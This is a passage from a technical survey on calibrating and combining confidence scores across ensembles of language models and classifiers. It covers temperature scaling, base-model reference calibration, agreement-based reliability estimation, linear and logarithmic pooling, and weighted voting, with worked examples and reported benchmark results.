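The paper calls $S(y)$ a "calibrated" log-likelihood, but it is not the probability that an answer is correct. An $S$ of −0.69 means that the answer's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.50 across the models. It does not show how many such answers are correct. $S$ can rank the candidates for one question, but it does not provide a cut-off for a cascade that needs an 80% chance of a correct answer.

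The experiments combined Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all instruction-tuned. The ensemble took the majority answer and used cross-scoring only when there was no majority. On ARC, a set of school science questions, cross-scoring raised accuracy to 89.00%, from 83.90% with random tie-breaking. Three answers from Qwen alone, the strongest model, reached 85.97%. Applying cross-scoring to every question gave 88.50%, so using it to overrule majorities didn't help.

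Other results were less impressive. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points on six MMLU subjects, but its figures for the individual subjects average 2.0. On GSM8K, with three answers from each model, accuracy rose one point to 77.16%, below the 82.55% achieved with nine answers from Qwen. When the models first debated the GSM8K problems for three rounds, cross-scoring raised accuracy from 81% to 84.88%.

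One GSM8K result is best ignored because it conflicts with other figures in the paper. With one answer per model, accuracy supposedly rose from 47.87% to 70%. This equals the stated upper bound, which is presumably the share of questions that at least one model got right. But the paper also gives 71% for cross-scoring every question in the same setting, which would exceed the bound, and its text reports only the one-point gain for GSM8K without debate.

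All these comparisons use random tie-breaking as the baseline. They show that cross-scores carry useful information, but not that breaking ties with cross-scores works better than breaking them with each model's raw score for its own answer.

### Standardised scores and ranks

Another option is to rescale each member's scores by their own distribution. The z-score subtracts a model's mean score over a batch of questions and divides by the standard deviation:

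$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{sd}(s)}.$$

This removes both the offset and the scale. Replacing scores with their ranks within the batch also removes any distortion that preserves the order of a model's answers. Neither method needs labels or extra queries, but both assume that the models in the ensemble are equally reliable on average.

For example, suppose that a strong model and a weak one are both calibrated, and that each gives three different scores equally often:

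| Answers | Strong model's score | Weak model's score | z-score in both | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest third | 0.98 | 0.70 | +1.22 | 1 |
| Middle third | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| Least sure third | 0.82 | 0.30 | −1.22 | 3 |

The raw scores were comparable here, and standardising them made them worse. The strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 50%, but both now have the same set of standardised scores, so the weak model's 0.70 ranks above the strong model's 0.90. If every pairing of scores is equally common and ties are settled by a coin flip, the ensemble takes the weak model's answer half the time, even though that model's highest-scoring answers are less reliable than the strong model's lowest-scoring ones.

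When z-scores are computed within each batch, a model's average is zero on both easy and hard batches, so a fixed cut-off accepts answers of very different quality. Ranks also spread a polarised model's nearly identical scores, such as 0.998 and 0.999, over the whole range, making tiny differences look meaningful.

Standardising is safer when the members have similar accuracy. It can be combined with cross-scoring by dividing each model's scores by their typical spread across a question's candidates. This removes the differences in scale, but it also gives a more accurate model no more weight than a less accurate one. The spread should be estimated from many questions, because standardising within a single question with two candidates turns every model's scores into +1 and −1, and averaging them is then equivalent to a majority vote.

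### Borrowing the scale of a base model

Base models are often well calibrated on option letters, and post-training usually spoils this. If the base model behind a tuned member is available, its probabilities can stand in for labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature to the tuned model so that its probabilities come as close as possible to the base model's. If $p_k$ is the base model's probability for option $k$ and $q_k(T)$ the tuned model's at temperature $T$, the method minimises

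$$\sum_{x \in \text{agree}}\ \sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x;T)}.$$

The sum covers only questions on which both models choose the same option. On the others, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. The tuned model is usually more accurate, so matching its confidence to the base model's on those questions would leave it underconfident.

Disagreements can also make the fit fail. Suppose there are two options and the tuned model prefers A, to which the base model gives 0.3. Raising the temperature $T$ can lower the tuned model's probability for A towards 0.5 but never below it, so the fit keeps raising $T$ without limit. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition: a finite best temperature exists if and only if the tuned model's logits have a higher average when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. Luo,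 Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that, for any number of options, the fit fails when the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share. A counterexample has logits of 4, 3, 0 and 0 and base probabilities of 0.19, 0.79, 0.01 and 0.01. The two averages are 3.13 and 1.75, so the best temperature is finite, although the base probability of the tuned model's choice is below the even share of 0.25.

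On MMLU, DACA, the agreement-only method, cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels reached 0.097, but it had only a small validation set to fit on for each subject. The reference can also be a base model other than the model's own. For GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, using each of three small open base models as the reference reduced ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. An ensemble could therefore try one base model as the reference for all its members, if they all return token probabilities.

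The corrected scores still aren't equally good. *SupportCal* tested DACA on 12 tuned models, again with MedMCQA, along with a refinement that gives disagreements a partial weight. The weight is larger when the base model and several other base models also give substantial probability to the tuned model's choice. These are five of the 12 models:

| Model | Raw ECE | ECE after DACA | ECE after SupportCal |
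|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.337 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.231 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.504 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.249 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.383 | 0.138 | 0.109 |

Both methods removed most of the error, but a corrected 0.8 from Yi-1.5-6B is still much less trustworthy than one from Yi-1.5-9B. In the median case, the base and tuned models chose different options on 29% of the MedMCQA questions and 47% of those in MathQA, a set of math word problems. DACA ignores the questions on which the models disagree when fitting the temperature, but still applies the temperature to them.

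For free-text answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tuned model's score with one from the base model. The base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer, and the score is the mean probability the base model gives the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2-7B. On two harder sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the new scores had ECEs of 0.21 to 0.32, whereas temperature scaling with labels reached 0.05 to 0.13.

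Running a second model for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's internal states to the base model's. At inference, this version needs only the output layer of the base model. Its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full base model. It worked about as well on question sets it had not seen in training, while the ECE of labelled temperature scaling rose by 0.089 when it was moved to a new set. Both versions need the base model's weights, so they don't suit ensemble members whose weights are private.

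### When the tuned model reasons first

A base model's scores work badly as confidence scores for a reasoning model's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used Qwen3 base models to score the responses of five Qwen3 reasoning models. Over five question sets, the AUROC of these scores averaged 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the model, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Scoring only the final answer gave 0.46 to 0.51, which is about chance. The paper suggests that long reasoning is too unlike the text that base models learned from.

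Another substitute for labels is the model's agreement with itself. In the simplest version, the model answers each of 400 unlabelled questions twice. The program records the first answer's token score and whether the second answer agrees, then fits isotonic regression as if agreement meant correctness. One pair of answers is weak evidence about a question, but pooling many questions shows how often the model repeats answers with a given score. After that, the model answers each new question only once, and the fitted curve converts the answer's token score into an estimated agreement rate.

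Over 36 combinations of model and question set, this cut the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, close to the 0.051 of a similar two-stage method trained with labels. AUROC stayed near 0.65. A correction taken from one set of mathematics problems and applied to another was worse than none, with an ECE of 0.140 against 0.101 for the raw scores.

The method assumes that a model repeats an answer about as often as such answers are right. A model that makes the same mistake every time violates this assumption, and its wrong answers get high corrected scores. In an ensemble, the method would therefore favour the model that repeats its answers most consistently, even when they are wrong.

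### Estimating reliability from agreement between models

Comparing different models should catch some of those mistakes. If three members answer many questions and one often differs from the other two, it is probably the least accurate. Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a statistical method in 1979, for human observers. It uses the members' answers and ignores their scores:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth.
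2. For each member $j$, estimate $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$, the probability that it answers $l$ when the truth is $k$.
3. Use these estimates to recompute how likely each possible truth is, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If member $j$ answered $v_j$ and a share $\rho_k$ of all questions have the truth $k$, step 3 computes

$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid v_1, \dots, v_N) \propto \rho_k \prod_{j=1}^{N} \pi^{(j)}_{k v_j}.$$

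The product is valid only if the members' errors are independent given the true label. The method also needs labels with a fixed meaning, such as "complied" and "not complied". The answer letters in a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning, so a simpler version that uses one accuracy per member suits them better.

With two possible answers and three members, the accuracies follow directly from the agreement rates. If members $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and agree on a share $c_{ij}$ of the questions, independence gives

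$$2c_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

If three members have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the first and second would agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. We can calculate the accuracies from those agreement rates without labels, as long as the members are better than chance. An accuracy estimated this way could also supply the average level that z-scores remove.

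Now suppose that the first member is right 90% of the time, while the other two are right only 70% of the time but come from the same base model and agree on 95% of the questions. The first member agrees with each of them on 66%. The same calculation now puts the first member's accuracy at 67% and the other two at 97%, because the errors the weaker models share raise their agreement and inflate their estimated accuracy. An ensemble weighted by these estimates would choose the two weaker models' answer whenever they agree. A few dozen labelled questions would be enough to reveal a mistake this large. A later section reports how often real models share errors.

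*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on three commercial models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each passage from a financial statement met an accounting rule, failed to meet it or was not covered by it. The test used 8,837 cases on which the models disagreed and human analysts had supplied the answer. The method and a majority vote both had a weighted F1 of 0.671 (an average over the three labels that reflects both missed cases and false alarms), while Gemini alone reached 0.713.

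GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of these cases, which lowered the vote's score. Akasukpe and colleagues explain that three members are too few to estimate a table of nine probabilities for each, so the method defaulted to the majority answer. MACE, a related method that estimates a single reliability number per member, scored 0.722.

They also used agreement to put the models' stated confidences, which are not token probabilities, on one scale. The procedure alternates between fitting a temperature for each model to the current estimate of the truth and updating that estimate from the corrected scores. The fitted temperatures were 14.36 for GPT-4.1, 5.73 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, so the least reliable model, GPT-4.1, did get the highest temperature. ECE fell from 0.811 to 0.508 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.215 to 0.123 for Gemini, but rose from 0.211 to 0.276 for Claude. The combined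 answers were no better than those from averaging the uncorrected scores. These results used an upper limit of 20 on the temperatures. Lowering the limit to 5 reduced weighted F1 from 0.672 to 0.503, and it would have been impossible to tell which limit was better without the analysts' labels.

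## Averaging probabilities over a fixed set of answers

When all the models in an ensemble assign probabilities to the same list of answers, the ensemble can average those probabilities without anyone deciding in advance which model to trust. Differences in scale are still a problem, because a model with probabilities close to 0 and 1 pulls the average further than a model with less extreme ones.

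### Two ways to average

Let $p_m(k)$ be member $m$'s probability for option $k$, and let $M$ be the number of members. The linear average is the arithmetic mean:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k).$$

The logarithmic average takes the geometric mean for each option and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{log}}(k) = \frac{\prod_m p_m(k)^{1/M}}{\sum_j \prod_m p_m(j)^{1/M}}.$$

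*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear average to a logical "or" and the logarithmic average to a logical "and". Strong support from one member is enough to keep an option in contention under the linear average, while the logarithmic average requires some support from every member. Suppose three members choose between X and Y and give X probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.01. The linear average for X is 0.54, so X wins. The logarithmic average is 0.35, so Y wins because the third member is very confident in it, even though the other two favor X.

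If any member gives an option a probability of zero, the logarithmic average rules that option out. The very low defaults that some software fills in for missing options have nearly the same effect. If the software fills in a log-probability of −100 for one of three members, the option's average log-probability falls by about 33, and the option loses even if the other two members give it 0.99. The linear average is safer here because none of the $M$ members can change an option's average by more than $1/M$.

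In the running example, model A gives option X a probability of 0.98, while model B gives X 0.30 and Y 0.70. The logarithmic average takes the geometric means, $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.30} = 0.542$ for X and $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.70} = 0.118$ for Y, and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives X 0.82. The second row of the table uses the temperatures that earlier matched each model's score to its accuracy, $T = 3$ for A and $T = 0.5$ for B.

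| Probabilities for X | A | B | Linear average | Logarithmic average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.82 | X |
| Corrected | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Y |

The correction reverses the ensemble's answer under both averages. With two members and two options, both averages always pick the answer of the member whose probabilities are further from 0.5. The corrected figures are close to the 42% chance for A's answer that the formula for independent errors gave earlier.

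### A model's temperature acts as its weight

The reversal is easiest to understand in the logarithmic average. If $z_{m,k}$ is member $m$'s logit for option $k$ and $T_m$ is its temperature, then

$$\log p_m(k) = \frac{z_{m,k}}{T_m} - c_m,$$

where $c_m$ is the same for every option and so drops out when the result is rescaled. This leaves

$$p_{\text{log}}(k) \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{z_{m,k}}{T_m}\Bigr).$$

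Each member's logits therefore have a weight of $1/T_m$. Averaging raw probabilities sets every $T_m$ to 1, which, as in cross-scoring, gives extra weight to any model whose training has inflated its logits.

In the example, the corrections give A a weight of 1/3 and B a weight of 2, so B's influence relative to A's grows sixfold. Before correction, the log-odds for X are 3.89 from A and −0.85 from B, with a mean of 1.52. After correction, they are 1.30 and −1.69, with a mean of −0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45.

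Real models differ enough for this to matter. The temperatures that Ma and colleagues fitted on GSMHard differed by a factor of about two, so a raw logarithmic average of such models would overweight some of them by about the same factor. In that case, the hidden weights would have been larger for the more accurate models. Raw averages can do well for reasons like this, but only by luck. If an ensemble included an inaccurate model that is nearly certain of its answers, such as Gemma 3 4B, the hidden weight would favour that model instead.

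The linear average has no equally simple formula, but peaked models also gain influence in it, up to a limit. Doubling A's logits would raise its probability for X from 0.98 to 0.9996. The raw linear average for X would rise only from 0.64 to 0.65, while the logarithmic average would rise from 0.82 to 0.97. Once every model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the linear average amounts to a majority vote, so it is probably the better choice for polarised models when there are no labels to correct them with.

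### Why calibrating every member is not enough

Suppose temperature scaling has calibrated two members perfectly, and both give X a probability of 0.8. The right combined probability depends on how much evidence they share. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and the members' evidence is independent given the correct answer, their odds multiply. Each member's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the combined probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the second member is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence and the combined probability stays at 0.8.

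Both averages give 0.8 in both cases. No rule that uses only the two probabilities could do better, because the inputs are identical. Language models learn from overlapping text, so most pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and we can only find out where by testing them on labelled questions.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more distinct forecasts of an event are each calibrated, any weighted linear average that mixes them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the middle.

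A short calculation shows why. Let $y$ be 1 if X is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated probabilities for X, and let $\bar p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2$ be their average, with weights that sum to 1. Calibration implies that the covariance of $y$ with each $p_i$ equals the variance of $p_i$, so

$$\text{Cov}(y, \bar p) = w_1 \text{Var}(p_1) + w_2 \text{Var}(p_2).$$

The variance of the average itself is smaller than this by $w_1 w_2 \text{Var}(p_1 - p_2)$. The straight line that best predicts $y$ from $\bar p$ therefore has the slope

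$$\frac{\text{Cov}(y,\bar p)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)} = 1 + \frac{w_1 w_2\,\text{Var}(p_1 - p_2)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)}.$$

A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. Here the slope is greater than 1 unless the two members always give the same probability, so the true chance of X varies more than the average does. The average is therefore underconfident, and more so when the members disagree more.

For example, suppose that two members each have an ECE of zero, that each gives X either 0.8 or 0.2, equally often, and that their evidence is independent. They agree on 68% of questions, where the average gives their shared choice a probability of 0.8 but the true probability is 0.94. On the other 32%, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The ensemble's ECE is therefore about 0.10.

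The theorem assumes that the models in the ensemble are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging lowers their confidence and may cancel part of the error. An average of raw scores can therefore be better calibrated than an average of corrected scores, even though each model's raw scores are worse calibrated than its corrected ones.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the option that the ensemble chooses:

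1. In a linear average, the ensemble's score is the mean of the members' probabilities for that option.
2. Each member gives its own favourite at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's choice.
3. The ensemble's mean score therefore cannot exceed the average of the members' mean scores.
4. If each member's mean score equals its accuracy, the ensemble's mean score cannot exceed the members' average accuracy.

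If three calibrated members are each right 80% of the time and the ensemble is right 85% of the time, the ensemble's mean score is at most 0.80, so it is underconfident by at least 5 percentage points. The mean score of an ensemble of calibrated members can match its accuracy only if the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member, in which case combining them has little benefit.

The argument doesn't carry over to logarithmic averages with more than two options. Suppose one member gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. The linear average gives the first option 0.60, but the logarithmic average gives it 0.83, because each of the other options gets only 0.01 from one of the members. Whether 0.83 is too high or too low again depends on how independent the members are.

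Wu and Gales tested the linear average on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting corrections and 10,000 for the test. Each ensemble in this table combined networks of a single design:

| Design | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, a temperature per member before averaging | ECE, one temperature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
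| LeNet | 49% | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81% | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 83% | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Correcting after averaging gave the lowest ECE in every row, but its advantage over correcting before averaging is clear only for LeNet. For the other designs, the difference is within the reported uncertainty, and DenseNet-121 needed no correction. Accuracy hardly changed when each member had its own temperature, presumably because networks of the same design have similar distortions.

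Because the temperatures minimised ECE rather than the usual loss, correction after averaging lowered ECE for DenseNet-100 but worsened the average loss from 0.670 to 0.685.

A second experiment is closer to an ensemble of different language models. Wu and Gales corrected the ensemble of each design and then averaged the four results, with fitted weights that ranged from 0.02 for LeNet to 0.49 for Wide ResNet. The combination had an ECE of 0.0224, slightly higher than that of any of the four corrected ensembles. Scaling the combined output with one more temperature reduced its ECE to 0.0120, lower than that of any of the four.

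### Correcting the combined output

That further temperature, $T^*$, adjusts the averaged probabilities just as an ordinary temperature adjusts one model's. For the two members that both give 0.8, $T^* = 0.5$ squares the odds and produces 0.94, while $T^* = 1$ leaves 0.8 unchanged. The fitted value is in effect an estimate of how much evidence the members share. Because a single value is fitted to all the questions in the calibration set, it will be too high for some and too low for others.

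Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction, which passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. This function is an S-shaped curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two fitted parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 3 changes 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.2 to 0.06 but leaves 0.5 as it is, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the earlier example with independent members. *Combining probability forecasts* covers events that either happen or don't, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of quantities.

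Adjusting the members' own temperatures can change the ensemble's answer. A second temperature, $T^*$, cannot replace that correction because it changes only the confidence in the answer. For example, the raw linear average of A and B gives X a probability of 0.64, and X stays ahead at any $T^*$. If nothing depends on the ensemble's score, $T^*$ is unnecessary.

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) used both corrections in turn. The researchers fine-tuned text encoders, which are language models that classify text instead of writing it, to sort Reddit posts into four categories: anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. They trained 12 encoders, three from each of four model families, and used a test set of 22,380 posts. All 12 were overconfident and needed temperatures between 1.32 and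 1.52. The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities with equal weights and fitted $T^*$ to the result.

| Ensemble | $T^*$ | ECE before $T^*$ | ECE after $T^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of MentalRoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.0051 | 0.0034 |
| Three runs of RoBERTa-base | 0.94 | 0.0076 | 0.0070 |
| One each of MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and RoBERTa-base | 0.89 | 0.0063 | 0.0033 |
| All twelve | 0.83 | 0.0120 | 0.0028 |

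All four values of $T^*$ are below 1, so the averages of corrected members were underconfident, as the theorem predicts. The ensembles with more varied members needed more sharpening, which also fits the theorem, although four ensembles is a small sample. The second correction lowered ECE for the mixed group of three by only about 0.3 percentage points and left its Brier score unchanged to four decimal places, because that ensemble was already close to calibrated.

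On posts from a separately collected set, the mixed group of three was overconfident instead. It needed a $T^*$ of 1.50, which halved its ECE from 0.066 to 0.033. The value of 0.89 from the original posts would have sharpened its scores and made the overconfidence worse. Boulila and colleagues therefore recommend refitting $T^*$ on labelled examples from any new source; 892 were enough here. In their cross-checks, they used separate parts of the labelled data to fit the members' temperatures, choose the members and fit $T^*$, so that overfitting in one step would not carry over into another.

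### Fitting temperatures and weights together

Correcting members one at a time optimises each of them for working alone. The alternative is to choose the temperatures that give the ensemble itself the lowest loss. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared the two on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Their joint version applies one shared temperature to all members before averaging:

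$$\bar p(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{e^{z_{m,k}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{m,j}/T}}.$$

They report clear benefits from fitting $T$ to the ensemble instead of to each member. Applying one temperature after averaging worked about equally well.

Their study focuses on ensembles whose members all have the same architecture, and a shared temperature suits those best. It would not help A and B, because at any shared $T$, A's probability (0.98 before scaling) stays further from 0.5 than B's (0.70), so X still has the higher average. Members on different scales need different temperatures, even when all the temperatures are fitted to the ensemble's loss.

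Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, do this for pairs of image classifiers. Each pair consists of a large model and a much smaller "sidekick", and the method adds their logits with two fitted numbers:

$$z_{\text{duo}} = a\, z_{\text{large}} + b\, z_{\text{small}}.$$

The paper calls $a$ and $b$ temperatures, but they multiply the logits, so each corresponds to $1/T$. The result is a logarithmic average whose weights need not sum to 1, so the fit can adjust both how much to trust each model, through the ratio of $a$ to $b$, and how sharp the result should be, through their overall size. For the two calibrated members that both give 0.8, $a = b = 1$ yields 0.94 and $a = b = 0.5$ yields 0.8. If the sidekick is useless, the fit can set $b$ to zero and use only the large model.

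Zhou and colleagues paired four large models with many smaller ones and tested the pairs on five image sets. When the sidekick added at least 10% to the large model's computation, accuracy improved consistently on all five. Smaller sidekicks didn't improve accuracy and occasionally lowered it slightly. The fitted weights favoured the large model most when the sidekick was smallest, and became more even as the two approached the same size.

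Equal weights did much worse. With a very small sidekick, a plain average of the logits was significantly less accurate than the large model alone. Averaging a small language model equally with a strong one carries the same risk.

The pairs also ranked their answers better, with a higher AUROC than the large model alone in almost all cases. This was not only because the answers had improved, since AUROC also rose in a variant that kept the large model's answers and used the pair only to score them. Rescaling the large model's own scores could not have produced that gain. ECE changed little, because temperature scaling had already calibrated the large models well.

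The same approach extends to $M$ members with $M$ fitted numbers, which a modest calibration set can support. If two members are nearly identical, the data will determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. This is harmless until one of them changes, for example when its provider updates it.

More elaborate weights have a weaker record. Boulila and colleagues also tried a separate weight for each member in each category. These weights raised macro-F1 (a version of F1 that counts every category equally) by 0.005 on average on the data used for fitting, but on held-out data they beat equal weights in only two of five trials. Research on human forecasters has found much the same. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1993 judgment by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to work at least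 as well as fancier methods. The paper adds, however, that linear averages are underconfident.

### Averages between linear and logarithmic

The linear and logarithmic averages are two members of one family. Razafindralambo and colleagues study the generalised mean of order $r$,

$$p_r(k) \propto \Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k)^r\Bigr)^{1/r},$$

rescaled to sum to 1. Setting $r = 1$ gives the linear average, and letting $r$ approach 0 gives the logarithmic one. For the raw probabilities of A and B, $r = 0.5$ gives X 0.71, between 0.64 and 0.82. As $r$ grows without limit, the formula takes the highest probability that any member gives each option.

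They prove that for any $r$ from 0 to 1, the combined log-probability of the right answer on every question is at least as high as the average of the members' log-probabilities. For the linear average, this follows from the concavity of the logarithm. For the logarithmic average, the log of the geometric mean equals the members' average log-probability, and rescaling cannot lower it because the geometric means never sum to more than 1.

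If Y is the right answer in the worked question, models A and B gave the right answer probabilities of 0.02 and 0.70, which have a geometric mean of 0.12. The raw linear average gives Y 0.36, and the raw logarithmic average gives it 0.18. Both are above 0.12, as the theorem requires, but both methods still pick X. The guarantee doesn't require calibration, which helps explain why raw averaging often performs respectably. But it is only relative to the ensemble's average member, and B alone would have done much better here than either average.

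The guarantee fails outside this range. Suppose two members both give the right option 0.90, but one gives the two wrong options 0.03 and 0.07 and the other gives them 0.07 and 0.03. Taking the highest probability for each option gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.07. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the right option to 0.87, so the ensemble is less confident in it than either member.

In tests with ensembles of ten networks, the best order was between 0.3 and 0.5 on images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 on film reviews, and about 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Neither standard average was always better. The linear average did relatively poorly on the skin images, where two thirds of the examples belong to one class.

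For a mixed ensemble, correcting the members is probably more urgent than choosing $r$. On the worked question, switching between the two averages moved X's probability from 0.64 to 0.82 without changing the winner, whereas correcting A and B changed the winner under both averages. With enough labels, a builder can correct the members first and then compare a few values of $r$ by their loss on held-out questions.

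### Evidence from generative language models

Nearly all the results so far come from image classifiers and fine-tuned text encoders. For language models, Akasukpe and colleagues write in their study of accounting rules that scaling each model's temperature separately before aggregation reduces calibration error by 46%, a figure they credit to a paper by Liu and colleagues.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model, GPT-4, to rate the quality of texts. GPT-4 drafts scoring criteria from examples that human experts have rated, then revises the criteria where its ratings disagree with theirs. "Calibrating" here means bringing the model's ratings closer to the experts', as measured by correlation. On one set of news summaries, the average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.578 to 0.638. The method doesn't combine models or fit temperatures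 to their probabilities, so the 46% figure is not evidence for correcting models' probabilities before averaging them.

Akasukpe and colleagues averaged probabilities that language models stated in words, rather than token probabilities. On the cases where GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini disagreed, the linear average reached a weighted F1 of 0.672, about the same as the majority vote and below the 0.713 of Gemini alone. Its ECE, 0.290, was also worse than Gemini's or Claude's. As with the vote, the main cause was GPT-4.1's tendency to answer "not complied". A high temperature can reduce such a model's influence but cannot remove its preference for one label.

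The researchers also trained a combiner on the human labels, using decision trees, which can learn to discount GPT-4.1 when it answers "not complied" and to trust it otherwise. With only the models' probabilities and features derived from them, the combiner reached 0.727, barely above Gemini. Adding a numerical representation of the rule and the passage raised the score by about 8 points, and further tuning brought it to 0.817. Which model to trust therefore depended heavily on the text, and a fixed temperature or weight for each model cannot account for that.

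## Choosing or voting among whole answers

Averaging requires every model to score the same list of options. When the models write free text, the ensemble often has only one answer and one score from each model to choose from. Differences between the models' scoring scales then directly affect which answer is chosen.

### Rules for picking an answer

The simplest rule takes the answer with the highest score. It ignores agreement, so an answer that one member scores at 0.98 beats another that two members each score at 0.95.

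Voting takes agreement between members into account. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares several voting methods. A majority vote gives every member one vote and uses the scores only to break ties. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer. Another version adds up the square roots of the scores, which narrows the differences between members. Suppose member A gives answer X a score of 0.98, while two other members give answer Y scores of 0.50 and 0.45. X wins the confidence-weighted vote by 0.98 to 0.95, but Y wins the square-root vote by 1.38 to 0.99.

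Adding scores is only a rule of thumb. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, derive the weights that follow from probability theory if the members' errors are independent given the right answer. For a member whose chance of being right is $a$, with $m$ other candidate answers that it is equally likely to give when it is wrong, the weight is

$$w = \log\frac{a\,m}{1-a}.$$

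With two candidates, $m = 1$ and the weight is the log-odds of being right. If one member gives X a score of 0.95 and two members each give Y a score of 0.80, adding the scores selects Y, by 1.60 to 0.95. Adding the log-odds weights instead selects X, by 2.94 to 2.77, with a 0.54 probability that X is right.

Weighting votes by log-odds is better than adding scores when the scores are calibrated, but it is dangerous with raw scores. A raw score of 0.999 has a log-odds weight of 6.9, so five members at 0.80 are needed to outvote it. Adding scores limits the damage because no member can contribute more than 1.

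Developers who have labelled questions can also train a small model to choose among the answers. It takes all the scores and the pattern of agreement as input and estimates the probability that each answer is right.

### When two calibrated members disagree

Suppose models A and B are calibrated after a correction, and on a question with two options, A gives X a probability of 0.79 while B gives Y a probability of 0.84. Across questions where the models disagree like this, A can't be right 79% of the time and B 84% of the time, because the two rates can't add up to more than 100%.

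Each figure is an average over questions on which the models agree and questions on which they don't. If the errors are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand, questions with these two scores divide as follows:

| A and B | Share of questions | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Give different answers | 30% | 42% | 58% |

Y's chance of being correct is therefore about 0.58, well below B's calibrated 0.84. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, Y's chance would be 0.54, X's would be 0.39, and the two options that neither model chose would have a combined chance of 0.07.

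Calibrating each model separately gives no information about how often the two are wrong together. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which both are wrong. In the two-option case, Y's chance when they disagree is

$$\frac{0.21-q}{0.37-2q}.$$

If the models' errors are independent, $q = 0.034$ and Y has a 0.58 chance of being right. That chance rises to 0.65 if both models are wrong on 10% of the questions, and Y is certain to be right if A repeats every mistake that B makes. Shared errors make disagreements rarer, and when the models do disagree, the more accurate one is right more often.

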